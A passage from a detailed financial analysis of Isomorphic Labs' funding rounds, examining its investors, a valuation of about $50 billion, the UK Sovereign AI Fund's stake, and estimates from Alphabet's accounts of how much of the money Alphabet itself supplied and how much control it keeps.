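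Mehta and Buhler describe **a platform that produces many drugs**, the only one of the three that fits the price comfortably. Stripes cites the usual figure that 90% of drug candidates fail. The table applies different success rates to twenty programmes and values each success at $3.4 billion.

| Success rate | Successful drugs | Combined value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | $6.8 billion |
| 30% | 6 | $20.4 billion |
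| 50% | 10 | $34 billion |
| 100% | 20 | $68 billion |

These figures are generous, because they ignore the cost of the trials and the years of waiting, and they treat Isomorphic as the sole owner of every drug, although its partners will take much of the value of the shared ones. Many programmes also fail before they reach trials. Yet even a 50% success rate, five times the usual one, doesn't bring the total to $50 billion. Unless some of the current programmes are exceptionally valuable, most of that value has to come from programmes that Isomorphic hasn't started.

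That makes the rate of production crucial, and Hassabis has publicly raised his goal for it. In January, Fortune reported that he wanted a process that generates "dozens of drugs each year", and by November he was aiming for hundreds. The FDA approves only about fifty new drugs a year from the whole industry, so hundreds of approved medicines a year would be several times the output of all other companies combined.

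If he meant molecules ready for trials, the goal is less extraordinary, but the molecules would still have to go through those trials. Stripes cites data showing that the industry started 5,614 trials in 2024, fewer than at the 2021 peak, and that Phases 2 and 3 together take 7.1 years. A drug that entered Phase 2 in 2028 would finish Phase 3 in about 2035. By then the investors will have a good idea of how Isomorphic's first drugs perform in people, but will know little about whether its hundredth drug is as good.

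Stripes lists the lack of clinical results as a risk and notes that a competitor, Insilico Medicine, already has drugs in trials, but argues that Isomorphic's deeper modelling "should translate to better clinical success". All three cases depend on that prediction, and the platform case needs it to hold for one drug after another. The earlier investments described here don't support it. 23andMe failed to turn a general resource into a series of medicines, and Xaira hasn't had time to try.

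### Why it matters that newcomers led

Thrive Capital, which led both earlier rounds, invested again in November, but two firms with no previous stake negotiated the price. This makes the price somewhat more credible, because existing shareholders have a reason to favor a high one.

An investor who already holds $1 billion worth of shares and buys $100 million more at a price that is 10% too high overpays by about $9 million on the new shares, but gains $100 million on paper on the old ones. Venture firms report such gains to their limited partners, which helps them raise their next fund. A new investor would also overpay but has no old shares to mark up.

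The new investors are also more exposed to a fall in the company's value. Thrive bought some of its shares in 2025, presumably at a much lower price, and could still make money overall if the value fell below $50 billion. Greenoaks and Sequoia have only their Series C shares, unless they bought some privately from an earlier holder.

This reassurance has limits. The round was oversubscribed, and when many bidders want the same shares, those who set the price tend to be among the most optimistic. Either co-lead's investment could also have been small, and a firm that puts in 2% of a round has much less at risk than one that puts in 30%. Co-leads can check each other's work, but each can instead assume that the other has been careful.

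The new investors also have ties to Alphabet. Sequoia invested in Google in 1999, and all three firms backed Wiz, the cloud security company that Google agreed to buy for $32 billion in 2025. Firms like these benefit from good relations with a buyer of that size. They were less detached than an investor with no other dealings with Alphabet would have been, though this is no reason to think they agreed to a price they didn't believe in.

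It is hard to infer much from Thrive's move out of the lead. Thrive may have been unwilling to pay this price, but it could equally have already invested as much as it wanted to in one company, or Isomorphic may have wanted new lead investors.

### The unnamed investors

The "several other new investors" may have been small participants. Companies often leave these out of the announcement of a round this size, and some investors prefer not to be named. Stripes' pitch shows that at least one other growth investor wanted to buy shares, but it is not evidence that Stripes got any.

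Some of the unnamed investors may still become known. American mutual funds have to publish their holdings regularly, including shares in private companies, with an estimate of what each holding is worth. If a mutual fund is among the unnamed investors, it would have to disclose its stake this way. A family office or a foreign pension fund could stay anonymous for much longer.

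## The returning outside investors: Thrive Capital and three state-backed funds

Four outside investors bought shares again in November. Thrive Capital had led both earlier rounds, while MGX of Abu Dhabi, Temasek of Singapore and the UK Sovereign AI Fund had been shareholders for only six months. In the Series C announcement, Isomorphic Labs quoted only its own executives and the two new co-leads, so the evidence for why these four invested comes mainly from earlier statements. Those include nothing from MGX or Temasek.

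### Thrive Capital gives up the lead

Thrive Capital, Joshua Kushner's New York firm, puts large sums into a small number of companies, including OpenAI. Kushner gave this approach as one reason for Thrive's first investment in Isomorphic, saying in March 2025 that the firm backs "category-defining companies with singular conviction" and that Isomorphic had earned a rare position in drug discovery, according to Isomorphic Labs. When Thrive led again in May 2026, he told Isomorphic Labs that Thrive's conviction in the team had "only deepened" over the year because of progress on a unified drug design engine.

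Both statements are about the team and the technology. Kushner didn't mention a drug, a trial date or a price, and investors rarely voice doubts in a company's news release.

Nobody has explained why Thrive didn't lead a third time. The simplest explanation is the size of the round. The Series C was more than eight times as big as the first round and more than twice as big as the second. The round sizes are public, but the fractions in this example are invented. If Thrive had supplied half of the first round and a quarter of the second, it would have put in $825 million. A quarter of the $5 billion Series C would have cost another $1.25 billion, more than everything it had put in before. One would expect two firms to share the lead if the cheque was uncomfortably large for one.

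A limit on how much of a fund can go into one company, often between 10% and 20%, could have had the same effect. A $5 billion fund with a 15% limit could invest $750 million in Isomorphic, so the $825 million in the example would already have needed a second fund. Kushner's "singular conviction" could be evidence for or against this explanation, because a firm that likes big positions may negotiate a higher limit but also reaches the limit sooner. Firms can get around the limit by raising a separate vehicle for one deal, and Thrive has not said which of its funds own the shares.

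It's also possible that Isomorphic wanted someone other than Thrive to set the price. By May, Thrive was negotiating the price of a company it already partly owned, and doing so again at around $50 billion would have invited scepticism. Isomorphic clearly cares about how its rounds look. In its press release for the May round, Hassabis called the financing "a massive vote of confidence from a diverse group of top-tier international investors", and the company described it as further validation of its technology. Two new American lead investors made a better impression than Thrive leading a third time would have. This evidence is circumstantial, though, since growing companies often change lead investors for reasons unrelated to credibility.

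The less flattering possibility is that Thrive thought the price was too high. It bought some shares, so it can't have rejected the price outright, but a small purchase would also have been a cheap way to avoid embarrassing the company. Knowing how much Thrive invested would resolve much of this uncertainty. If it bought enough to keep its percentage stake, its stepping back from leading the round means very little.

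### MGX and Temasek

The state-backed investors in the May round are very different organisations. Bloomberg described them as sovereign wealth funds, and Buntz (2026), in *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’*, saw them as broadening the company's investor base geographically.

| Fund | Owner | What it invests in | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | Abu Dhabi state interests | AI, including data centres, chips and AI companies | Not published; press reports in 2024 gave a target of $100 billion |
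| Temasek | Singapore's finance ministry | Companies in most industries, worldwide | S$434 billion in March 2025 |
| UK Sovereign AI Fund | The UK government | British AI start-ups | £500 million |

Abu Dhabi set up MGX in 2024 with two founding partners, the sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI company G42. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, so the fund is not an ordinary financial investor. The country's government wants industries that will outlast its oil, and it has chosen AI as one of them.

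Medicine fits that plan reasonably well. In 2023, G42 and Mubadala combined their health businesses to form M42, which runs hospitals and works on a national programme to sequence Emirati genomes. Isomorphic will soon need hospitals and patients for its trials, and it says it wants partners to help it understand the mechanisms of disease. Abu Dhabi could offer some help with both. Insilico Medicine, one of Isomorphic's competitors, already has a research centre there.

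Temasek looks more like an investor that mainly wants a return. The finance ministry owns the company, which was founded in 1974, but Temasek says the government plays no part in its investment decisions. Singapore's annual budget draws on Temasek's expected returns, so the state benefits from a good investment even if no laboratory opens in Singapore. Temasek also has plenty of experience in health, and has invested in Verily, another Alphabet business. A $500 million investment in Isomorphic would be about 0.15% of its portfolio.

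Singapore has a large pharmaceutical industry and would presumably welcome more of it, but it has other agencies for attracting companies. Temasek is therefore less likely than MGX to have an industrial motive.

There is no public sign yet that either fund negotiated anything besides shares. In November Isomorphic Labs listed its locations as London, Cambridge in Massachusetts, and Lausanne. Its funding announcements mention no research agreement, trial site or technology licence in Abu Dhabi or Singapore. The company's planned "global infrastructure" for bioengineering could still involve such an arrangement. Where the company builds it will be better evidence of what the two funds wanted than anything available now.

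### The UK Sovereign AI Fund

The UK fund is much smaller but has explained itself in more detail. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, launched it on 16 April 2026 at Wayve, a British self-driving company. It invested in Isomorphic less than four weeks later. According to Computer Weekly's *Sovereign AI fund supports Hassabis startup, Isomorphic*, this was its third equity investment, after Callosum, an AI infrastructure company, and Ineffable Intelligence, which develops algorithms that learn from experience.

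Isomorphic was an odd choice by Sovereign AI's own criteria. The fund's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) describes early-stage investments of up to £10 million where government backing can have an outsized effect on a start-up's path, but Isomorphic was raising $2.1 billion at the time. The mismatch is visible in the headline of The Stack's *UK government's "pre-seed to growth" fund invests*, which pairs the fund's focus on young companies with the words "Google-owned AI lab".

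The government says the amount it paid is commercially sensitive and won't disclose it. UK Government's *Government’s Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company* gives a typical range of £1 million to £10 million but notes that every company's circumstances are different. Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups* shows the same range on the page, but its description for search engines goes up to £20 million.

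At $1.30 to the pound, £10 million would have been about 0.6% of the May round. It would buy less than 0.03% of a company worth $50 billion. Even if the fund had spent its entire £500 million on the Series C, it would have supplied only 13% of the round and received 1.3% of the company. So the UK's investment can't have made much financial difference to Isomorphic.

Besides cash, the fund offers the companies it supports up to 1 million hours of computing on the graphics processors (GPUs) in the country's public AI supercomputers. It also pays for ten fast-tracked visas for research staff, with decisions in one working day. Sovereign AI (2026) promised Isomorphic both kinds of help. A million GPU hours is only about 114 processors running for a year, though that could transform a small start-up. The visas may well be more useful to Isomorphic, because it has Alphabet's backing and, as Dina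 reports, Hassabis told Bloomberg in November that it had "very secure compute pipelines".

#### Why back a company that Alphabet controls?

The government's stated reason is that Isomorphic is being built in Britain. Joséphine Kant, the fund's head of ventures, called Isomorphic one of the most consequential companies in the world and said its team deserved "a country willing to match their ambition with its own". Kendall called it a "brilliant UK firm" and compared its work to penicillin and MRI scanners. The UK Government announcement describes the company as founded and headquartered in London and does not mention Alphabet or Google.

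Ministers seem to judge a company's nationality by where it does its work. In her launch speech, *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* (2026), Kendall called Wayve a "fantastic British company" and then listed Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis among its supporters. That definition makes sense if the aim is jobs and research, but it is harder to reconcile with the aim of relying less on foreign technology, which EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* (2026) gives as part of the fund's rationale.

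The main criticism came in July from *Who owns the future?* (Darling, 2026), which used freedom of information requests to find that American owners control more than a third of the companies the fund supports. That means at least four companies if it counts all nine then receiving money or computing time. The government had also attached no conditions to the investments, which Darling says leaves it helpless if a company moves abroad or sells itself to a technology giant. The article doesn't name Isomorphic, and the worry about a sale to a technology giant is out of date there because one founded the company.

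James Wise, the fund's chairman and a partner at the venture firm Balderton Capital, has replied to critics in several interviews. Sifted's *James Wise on why the Sovereign AI Unit criticism is wrong* covers the backlash to the fund's investments, Isomorphic's among them. The fullest account of his reasoning is in Anglofuturism's *James Wise*, a summary of another interview, in which he separates sovereignty into three levels:

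- Resilience, meaning that nobody abroad can suddenly switch off the country's access to computing. Several suppliers are enough for this, and they don't have to be British.
- Economic sovereignty, where people in Britain get some of the gains from AI.
- Full control, with companies under British law and aligned with the British state.

Isomorphic contributes mostly to the second. Wise's example is DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. He argues that the sale was not simply a loss for Britain, because the team stayed, its staff paid income tax and Alphabet spent billions in the country. Isomorphic is evidence for his view, since it is a London company that exists because DeepMind stayed in London after the sale.

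But all of those benefits came without the government owning any shares. Wise's argument is a good defence of letting foreign companies own British laboratories, but a much weaker case for spending public money on a stake in one. Isomorphic was already in London, and by November investors were offering it more money than it would accept, so it is difficult to see what a few million pounds from the government changed.

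The remaining justification is financial. Wise says that taxpayers bear the fund's losses and keep its gains, and its spokesman, Michael Gaffney, told EMEA Finance that it will produce a return for the Exchequer. The Isomorphic investment could do so. If a £10 million investment tripled, the £20 million profit would equal 4% of the fund. That would be a decent result, but a private investor would have bought those shares if the government hadn't.

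A better argument might involve clinical trials, although the government hasn't made it specifically about Isomorphic. The fund's website lists the UK's advantages in health as population-scale data, connected trial networks, an established regulator and the National Health Service. Isomorphic is about to need all of these. If owning shares helped persuade the company to run its trials in British hospitals, that could be worth far more to the country than the profit on the shares. But the government could try to persuade the company without being a shareholder.

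Other investors also shouldn't read much into the government's approval. Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026) reports that, at the fund's launch, Wise boasted of meeting a company's founders on a Monday, doing due diligence on the Tuesday and deciding on the Wednesday. That was a different company, and the fund may have spent longer on Isomorphic. But the fund promotes itself partly on speed, and as a small investor in a round that Thrive had already priced, it had little reason to repeat all of Thrive's work.

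### Conditions and national-security review

The absence of conditions follows from the fund's promise to give founders market terms. Thrive negotiated those terms in May and had no reason to ask for guarantees about British jobs. The government could have asked for a separate agreement, but the replies Darling obtained indicate that it hadn't done so for any company by July. The November purchase came later and could in principle have been different.

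It has instead set out expectations. The UK Government announcement says that every company the fund supports has a "meaningful presence" in the country and is set to create jobs there. On the fund's page about Isomorphic, dated August, Kendall goes further and talks of "making sure those breakthroughs are developed here". No published term obliges Isomorphic to do this or restricts where it keeps its intellectual property. The government has, however, reserved some rights to invest. Computer Weekly reports that some companies receiving public computing time have given the fund first refusal on a future investment.

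The Japanese company SoftBank made firmer commitments when it bought the chip designer Arm in 2016. It made legally binding promises to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and double the number of UK staff within five years. SoftBank was buying the whole company, which gave the government and the public much more reason to demand commitments. An investor with well under 1% of Isomorphic could not expect similar promises. Even SoftBank's promises did not stop Arm from choosing New York for its stock market listing in 2023.

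The National Security and Investment Act 2021 also gives the government powers that don't depend on owning shares. Ministers can block a purchase or impose conditions on it. An investor has to notify them before its stake passes 25% in a company working in certain sensitive fields, including parts of AI and synthetic biology. MGX and Temasek almost certainly own far less than that. Ministers can also examine a smaller stake if it gives the investor material influence over the company's policy, for instance through a board seat combined with special access to its technology.

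Outsiders can't tell whether the government examined these investments. It has to publish a notice when it blocks a deal or attaches conditions, but it doesn't normally name the deals it clears. A 1% or 2% stake with no board seat would give it little reason to intervene. The terms of MGX's shares matter more than their number, because a foreign state might want access to IsoDDE, which a shareholder vote wouldn't provide.

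### What it means that every earlier investor bought again

All seven investors that Isomorphic had named before November took part in the Series C. They presumably know the company better than any newcomer does, and they chose to pay the new price.

Investors usually buy again to keep their percentage of the company, though Isomorphic hasn't said whether its investors have a right to do so. In theory, an investor who declines loses little. If the new shares are sold at a fair price, the old shares keep their value, and the investor gives up only a share of any later gains on the new money.

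An existing investor that skips a round can also hurt itself, though, because new investors will notice and ask why someone with inside knowledge stayed away. That could lower the price of the round, and with it the value of the shares the investor already owns. Skipping the round might also annoy a company whose next round the investor would like to join. Some share agreements contain a "pay-to-play" clause, which takes away an investor's preferred rights if it doesn't buy its portion of a later round. Companies mostly use these clauses when money is hard to raise, so there is little reason to expect one here.

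All this gives an existing investor a good reason to buy at least a few shares, and the announcement doesn't distinguish between a few and many. This is how different cheques would affect an investor that owned 2% before the round:

| Amount invested in the Series C | Stake afterwards | Effect on percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | Falls |
| $25 million | 1.85% | Falls |
| $100 million | 2% | Stays the same |
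| $250 million | 2.3% | Rises |

Isomorphic could truthfully count the last three as participation, but only the investor that spent $250 million would have been increasing its bet. The one that spent $25 million would have passed up most of its opportunity to invest, which might suggest that it had doubts about the price.

The seven decisions were also less independent than they look. Alphabet owns GV and CapitalG, so three of them came from one corporate group. Three of the four outside investors answer to governments that may want something besides a return, and the UK fund's cheque was probably tiny. MGX, Temasek and the UK fund had also first decided to invest only six months earlier. Unless something went badly wrong over the summer, their reasons would still have applied in November, and refusing then would have been an awkward admission. Thrive's decision is the most informative because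 it had known the company longest and is the most purely commercial of the four, though it no longer led the round.

Full participation by the earlier investors is only weak evidence that Isomorphic's research is going very well. Suppose they would all take part 95% of the time if it was going very well, and 80% of the time if it was going all right. Someone who thought the two equally likely should raise the chance of "very well" from 50% to about 54% on hearing that everyone took part, but lower it to 20% on hearing that somebody declined. These figures are made up, but the asymmetry is realistic, because investors have many reasons to take part and need a fairly strong one to stay out.

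## How much of the money is Alphabet's own

Alphabet and its two investment arms probably supplied about a third of the $600 million that Isomorphic raised in March 2025 and almost three quarters of the $2.1 billion it raised in May 2026. Both estimates come from a line in Alphabet's accounts that doesn't name Isomorphic, so they could be quite inaccurate. The accounts that cover the Series C are not due until early 2027.

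### Three routes for the same money

Alphabet buys Isomorphic shares both directly and through GV and CapitalG. GV, which began in 2009 as Google Ventures, invests in companies from their first months onwards. The successes of its large life-science practice include Flatiron Health and Foundation Medicine, two cancer data companies that Roche later bought. CapitalG began in 2013 as Google Capital and invests in bigger, faster-growing companies, such as Stripe and Airbnb.

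Most venture firms collect money from many limited partners, but GV and CapitalG each have only one, Alphabet. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* lists both among its Other Bets, the segment in which Alphabet reports its businesses outside Google. The list doesn't name Isomorphic, but it ends with "among others". The money GV invests therefore comes from Alphabet, and most of any profit goes back there.

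The two firms do choose their own investments, and some of their choices have been awkward for Alphabet. GV bought shares in Uber in 2013 and still owned them in 2017, when Alphabet's Waymo sued Uber over stolen trade secrets. Later that year CapitalG led a $1 billion investment in Lyft, Uber's main American rival.

Uber and Lyft were outside companies, however, while Isomorphic belongs to Alphabet and its chief executive also runs Google DeepMind. To turn it down, GV's partners would have had to tell Alphabet, their only source of money, that one of its own ventures was too risky or too expensive. They may well be free to do that, but it is harder than turning down an outside company.

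### What Alphabet and GV said about Isomorphic

In Isomorphic Labs' May announcement, Ruth Porat, president and chief investment officer of Alphabet and Google, credited the company with "extraordinary progress" and said Alphabet was excited by "the early promise of the technology platform". She called its trajectory "encouraging" and said she expected the money to bring treatments to market faster.

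Porat's comment about "early promise" is warm but a little more careful than what Isomorphic's own executives said in the same release. Hassabis said the company had shown its approach to be "fundamentally sound", and Jaderberg said the drug design engine "works". Isomorphic has no drug in trials, so "early promise" is the better description.

Krishna Yeshwant, a doctor and managing partner at GV, mostly praised Isomorphic's team, which he called "the premier group at the intersection of AI and drug discovery". His one claim about the science was that the company's approach could produce medicines that "will be better understood earlier in the process". Presumably he meant that better predictions would reveal a molecule's problems before anyone has paid for a trial. If so, his argument is narrower than the one Greenoaks' Mehta made in November, because it doesn't depend on trials getting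 quicker.

The May release quotes nobody from CapitalG. The November release from Isomorphic Labs has no statement from Alphabet or either of its funds.

### Why Alphabet's money says little about the price

Yeshwant's opinion has some value because he has spent years investing in medicine, and venture partners usually earn a share of their fund's profits, which gives them a personal reason to avoid bad deals. GV's and CapitalG's decisions to invest are mild evidence that specialists inside the group think well of Isomorphic, but much weaker evidence that the company is worth $50 billion, because overpaying costs Alphabet so little.

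Suppose Isomorphic is truly worth $25 billion after an investment, but the investors have agreed to value it at $50 billion. A newcomer who pays $1 billion gets a 2% stake worth $500 million and loses half its money. If Alphabet already owns 85% and makes the same purchase, it also gets shares worth $500 million, but 85% of the other $500 million adds to the value of the shares it already owned. Alphabet loses only the remaining $75 million, which benefits the other shareholders.

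This holds for the parent whichever part of Alphabet invests, though GV's partners would care more because their own fund would show the loss. A round's price is more informative when investors outside Alphabet and its arms supply a larger share of the money.

### Estimating the outside share from Alphabet's accounts

Alphabet's accounts have to include the cash that outsiders pay for shares in the companies it controls. This cash appears on a line called "sale of interest in consolidated entities". A consolidated entity is a controlled company whose whole results the parent includes in its own accounts. The method has three steps:

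1. When Alphabet, GV or CapitalG buys new Isomorphic shares, the cash only moves from one part of the group to another. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report for April to June, states that the accounts eliminate transactions of this kind.
2. When an outsider such as Thrive buys new shares, cash enters the group, and Alphabet reports it on this line.
3. The size of the round minus the amount on the line is what Alphabet and its arms paid, provided that Isomorphic was the only company selling shares and that the outsiders paid in full that quarter.

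The line shows $400 million for the first half of 2025 and nothing for the second quarter, so all of it arrived by 31 March, the day Isomorphic announced its $600 million round. Subtracting it from the round leaves $200 million, or 33%, for Alphabet and GV. Thrive was the only outside investor that Isomorphic named, so it may have paid the entire $400 million.

By contrast, Alphabet and its arms supplied an estimated 73% of the May 2026 round. The line shows $558 million for the second quarter, which leaves $1.54 billion of the $2.1 billion round to Alphabet and its arms. The four named outsiders, Thrive, MGX, Temasek and the UK fund, would have paid an average of about $140 million each. Thrive led the round but, on this estimate, supplied at most 27% of it.

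Outsiders paid $958 million of the $2.7 billion raised in the two rounds, or about 35%. Press coverage suggested a larger share. Bloomberg called the May financing Isomorphic's "second round of outside capital", and Buntz put the total outside capital at about $2.6 billion, which is 2.7 times the amount in the accounts. Buntz's article lists Alphabet, GV and CapitalG as participants, so its mistake is only in calling their money outside capital.

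The same line helps explain the share issue of 31 August 2025, which matched no announced round. The line totals $400 million for all of 2025, according to edgar.tools, a site that republishes company filings. That equals the first-quarter amount, so no outside money arrived later in the year. The August shares must have gone to Alphabet, or to a holding company passing down cash it already had.

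### Testing the method on Waymo

Waymo has also sold shares to outsiders while remaining under Alphabet's control, so its rounds appear on the same line. The table combines Alphabet's own figures with those from two pages of the financial data site opencapital.sh, *Financing* and *Proceeds from Sale of Interest in Consolidated Entities*.

| Quarter | Cash from outsiders | Round that fits |
|---|---|---|
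| July to September 2024 | $285 million | Possibly an early part of Waymo's |
| October to December 2024 | $861 million | Waymo, $5.6 billion |
| January to March 2025 | $400 million | Isomorphic, $600 million |
| April to December 2025 | Nothing | None |
| January to March 2026 | $3.2 billion | Waymo, $16 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $558 million | Isomorphic, $2.1 billion |

The timing is the best evidence for the method. The last four quarters in which the line showed any cash were all quarters in which Waymo or Isomorphic had a funding round, and the line was empty for nine months in a row. If Alphabet's smaller businesses were regularly selling shares to outsiders, it would show a few hundred million dollars in most quarters.

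The amounts are harder to check. Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in its February 2026 round (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). If the $3.2 billion was all for Waymo, outsiders supplied 20% of that round and Alphabet about $12.8 billion. That split is plausible for a parent that still controls the company, but it doesn't confirm the method, because the Alphabet figure comes from the subtraction itself.

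The 2024 round gives a rough independent check. In July of that year Alphabet publicly committed up to $5 billion to Waymo over several years, and in October Waymo closed its $5.6 billion round. If Alphabet had put in the full $5 billion at once, outsiders would have paid $600 million. The line shows $861 million for that quarter, or $1.15 billion including the previous quarter. So either Alphabet held back part of its commitment or another business also sold some shares. The method correctly identifies Alphabet as by far the largest buyer, but its estimate could easily be wrong by a few hundred million dollars.

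### How far the estimates could be wrong

An error of that size matters a lot for Isomorphic's $5 billion round, though it hardly matters for a $16 billion one. The two main possible errors have opposite effects.

Some of the $558 million may have been for another company, in which case outsiders put less into Isomorphic than the estimate suggests and Alphabet put in more. The most likely company is Waymo, because an investor in its February round could have paid a few weeks late. Half of the $558 million would be less than 2% of that round.

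Or some of Isomorphic's investors may have paid after June. Large rounds often close in stages, and a state-backed fund may need approvals before it can send the money. In that case, outsiders supplied more of the May round than the second-quarter figure shows.

| Outside money in the May round | Share supplied by Alphabet and its arms |
|---|---|
| $279 million (half of the $558 million was for another company) | 87% |
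| $558 million (the main estimate) | 73% |
| $1.06 billion (another $500 million arrived after June) | 50% |

Alphabet's third-quarter report should show any late payments. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) gives the report's date as 28 October 2026. The estimates here use accounts to the end of June, when the line was $3,758 million for the year to date. If the nine-month total is the same, nobody paid late and the 73% estimate holds. If it's $500 million higher, the bottom row of the table becomes a serious possibility.

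The March 2025 estimate is a bit more reliable because the payment came in the right quarter, no others followed that year, and Waymo had no funding round around that time. Both estimates could still be wrong if outsiders received a security that Alphabet has to treat as debt, because the money would then be recorded on a different line.

### What this means for the Series C

Isomorphic says only that Alphabet made a "significant" investment in November. Based on the earlier rounds, Alphabet's share could fall anywhere in a wide range. The first row below assumes a hypothetical lower share, and the other two use the shares estimated for the March 2025 and May 2026 rounds.

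| Share of the Series C from Alphabet and its arms | They pay | Outsiders pay | Their share of all three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1 billion | $4 billion | 36% |
| 33% | $1.67 billion | $3.33 billion | 44% |
| 73% | $3.67 billion | $1.33 billion | 70% |

The November round had more outside investors than either of the other rounds, including two new leads, and Isomorphic turned some money away. This makes the bottom row less likely. It is still possible, because seven named outsiders sharing $1.33 billion would have paid $190 million each on average, which is more than the estimated average in May. If the bottom row is right, most of the money in the "largest biotech round" came from Isomorphic's own parent, Alphabet.

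Alphabet didn't need these investors' cash. It had $242 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June, about 48 times the size of the round. Its capital spending in the third quarter, which Hong puts at $51.4 billion, mostly for AI infrastructure, came to about $5 billion every nine days.

Alphabet has nevertheless been raising a lot of money itself, and reports that it brought in about $106 billion in the first half of 2026 by selling ordinary shares, preferred shares and debt. The $558 million from outsiders in the second quarter was tiny by comparison. Alphabet probably benefits more from the price that outside investors agree to, because it gives Isomorphic a market value that Alphabet couldn't credibly set alone. An outside price also makes staff shares easier to value, which helps with hiring.

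### Alphabet's remaining stake

How much the Series C changed Alphabet's undisclosed stake depends on three numbers:

new stake = old stake × (1 − fraction sold) + fraction Alphabet buys

The fraction sold and the fraction Alphabet buys are both fractions of the company after the round, and "Alphabet" includes GV and CapitalG. For example, if the round sold 10% of the company and Alphabet bought a fifth of the round, Alphabet bought 2% of the company. If it owned 85% before the round, it would own 85% × 0.9 + 2%, or 78.5%, afterward.

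To stay at 85%, Alphabet would have had to buy 85% of the new shares, for $4.25 billion. This table gives its stake after the round for three assumed starting points:

| Alphabet's share of the round | Starting from 85% | Starting from 70% | Starting from 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 63% | 49.5% |
| 20% | 78.5% | 65% | 51.5% |
| 33% | 79.8% | 66.3% | 52.8% |
| 73% | 83.8% | 70.3% | 56.8% |

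Only one of the twelve results is below half. If Alphabet had bought nothing, it would have needed more than 55.6% of the company before the round to keep a majority, which normally lets a shareholder choose the board. Because Alphabet did buy shares, the threshold was lower. If it bought a fifth of the round, the threshold was 53.3%.

Alphabet's stake before November was almost certainly well above that threshold. For Alphabet to own only 55.6%, everyone else had to own 44.4%. Even if staff held a generous 15%, outside investors needed a little over 29%. By the accounting estimate, they had paid $958 million in total, which would buy 29% only if the average valuation in the first two rounds was around $3.3 billion. At a post-money valuation of $3.3 billion, the May round alone would have sold 64% of the company, and Alphabet would not have agreed to sell that much at one-fifteenth of the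 valuation investors reportedly gave the company six months later.

So Alphabet almost certainly kept its majority if the accounting estimate is roughly right. Without that estimate, the argument is weaker. If outsiders had put in all $2.7 billion, an average valuation of about $9 billion, which is possible, would have brought Alphabet close to the threshold. But Alphabet took part in both rounds, so outsiders must have put in less.

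The 85% starting point is an assumption, though a reasonable one. It would be correct if staff had 10% and outside investors 5%, which implies that the outsiders invested at an average valuation of about $19 billion. At half that valuation, they would own about 10% and Alphabet about 80%.

#### Allowing for staff shares

Start-ups commonly set aside 10% to 20% of their shares for employees. Isomorphic has not published the details of its scheme, but it could be relatively generous because the company has to compete for AI researchers who can get very large offers elsewhere.

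New investors often ask a company to enlarge its pool of staff shares when they invest. If Isomorphic created staff shares equal to another 2% of the company after the round, the existing owners' stakes would shrink by 12% instead of 10%. Alphabet, after buying its fifth of the round, would own 76.8% instead of 78.5%, down from 85% before the round.

Staff options have the opposite effect on votes. Valuations normally count every option as a share, but an option carries no vote until its holder exercises it. Suppose unexercised options make up 10% of the company and Alphabet's economic stake is 78.5% on that full count. Alphabet would then own 78.5 of every 90 existing shares, giving it 87% of the votes if each share carries one.

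### When the accounts will cover the Series C

Alphabet will probably publish its next annual report in early February 2027. It filed the previous one, for 2025, with the American regulator on 5 February 2026, according to the SEC's *Form 10-K* (2026) filing record. A company of Alphabet's size must file within 60 days of the end of its financial year, so the legal deadline is 1 March 2027.

American companies don't file a separate report for the fourth quarter, which is when the Series C took place. The outside money that arrived in that quarter can be calculated by subtracting the nine-month amount in the October report from the full-year amount on the same line. If the result is $3 billion, Alphabet and its arms supplied about $2 billion, or 40% of the round.

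Waymo's fundraising shouldn't affect the figure much this time. Hong reports that Waymo closed a $5 billion loan in October, but Alphabet would record that as debt, not as a sale of shares. Late payment is a bigger problem, because the round was announced only six weeks before the end of the year. A surprisingly low figure could mean that Alphabet bought most of the round or that some investors hadn't paid yet, and the report for the first quarter of 2027 would be needed to tell which.

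## How Alphabet's control changes as outsiders buy in

Alphabet almost certainly still controls Isomorphic Labs after the Series C. It probably owns well over half of the shares, Alphabet's chief scientist runs the company, and Isomorphic's technology began at Google DeepMind. New shareholders reduce Alphabet's percentage of the votes but don't weaken the other two connections, so Isomorphic could still depend heavily on Alphabet even with many outside owners.

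### Votes and board seats

A shareholder with most of the votes can normally choose the board, and the board hires the chief executive. UK records showed Alphabet in that position in late 2025, when Endole listed it as the only "person with significant control" of Isomorphic Labs Limited. The term broadly means someone who has more than 25% of the shares or votes, or can choose most of the directors.

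The entry gives little idea of Alphabet's actual percentage, because another company sits between Alphabet and Isomorphic. Sifted's *DeepMind AI drug discovery spinout Isomorphic Labs quadruples R&D spend* (2024) reported that Isomorphic had raised £182 million that August from its immediate holding company, an American entity belonging to Alphabet. If Alphabet has a majority stake in that entity, UK law treats Alphabet as holding all of the entity's shares in Isomorphic. The register would therefore look the same whether Alphabet owned 51% of the American company or all of it. If Alphabet lost its majority and had no other way to control the American company, Isomorphic would have to update the register, normally within weeks.

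If the outside investors bought into a holding company, this is the most likely one. Readers can check this against the UK company's annual confirmation statement, which reports changes of shareholder. CorpSignals, a site that republishes register data, lists one dated 23 February 2026 and marked "with updates". If Thrive bought shares in the UK company in 2025, it should be named in that statement.

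The UK company's two directors look like routine group appointments. Companies House lists Kenneth Yi as an attorney and Valentine Bohan as a business executive. Endole connects Yi with DeepMind Holdings and Bohan with Fitbit, both Alphabet companies. They seem unlikely to decide which drugs Isomorphic develops, so another board, whose members the company hasn't published, presumably makes the important decisions. According to Alphabet's annual report for 2025, some of the Other Bets have their own boards with independent members and outside investors, but the report doesn't identify them.

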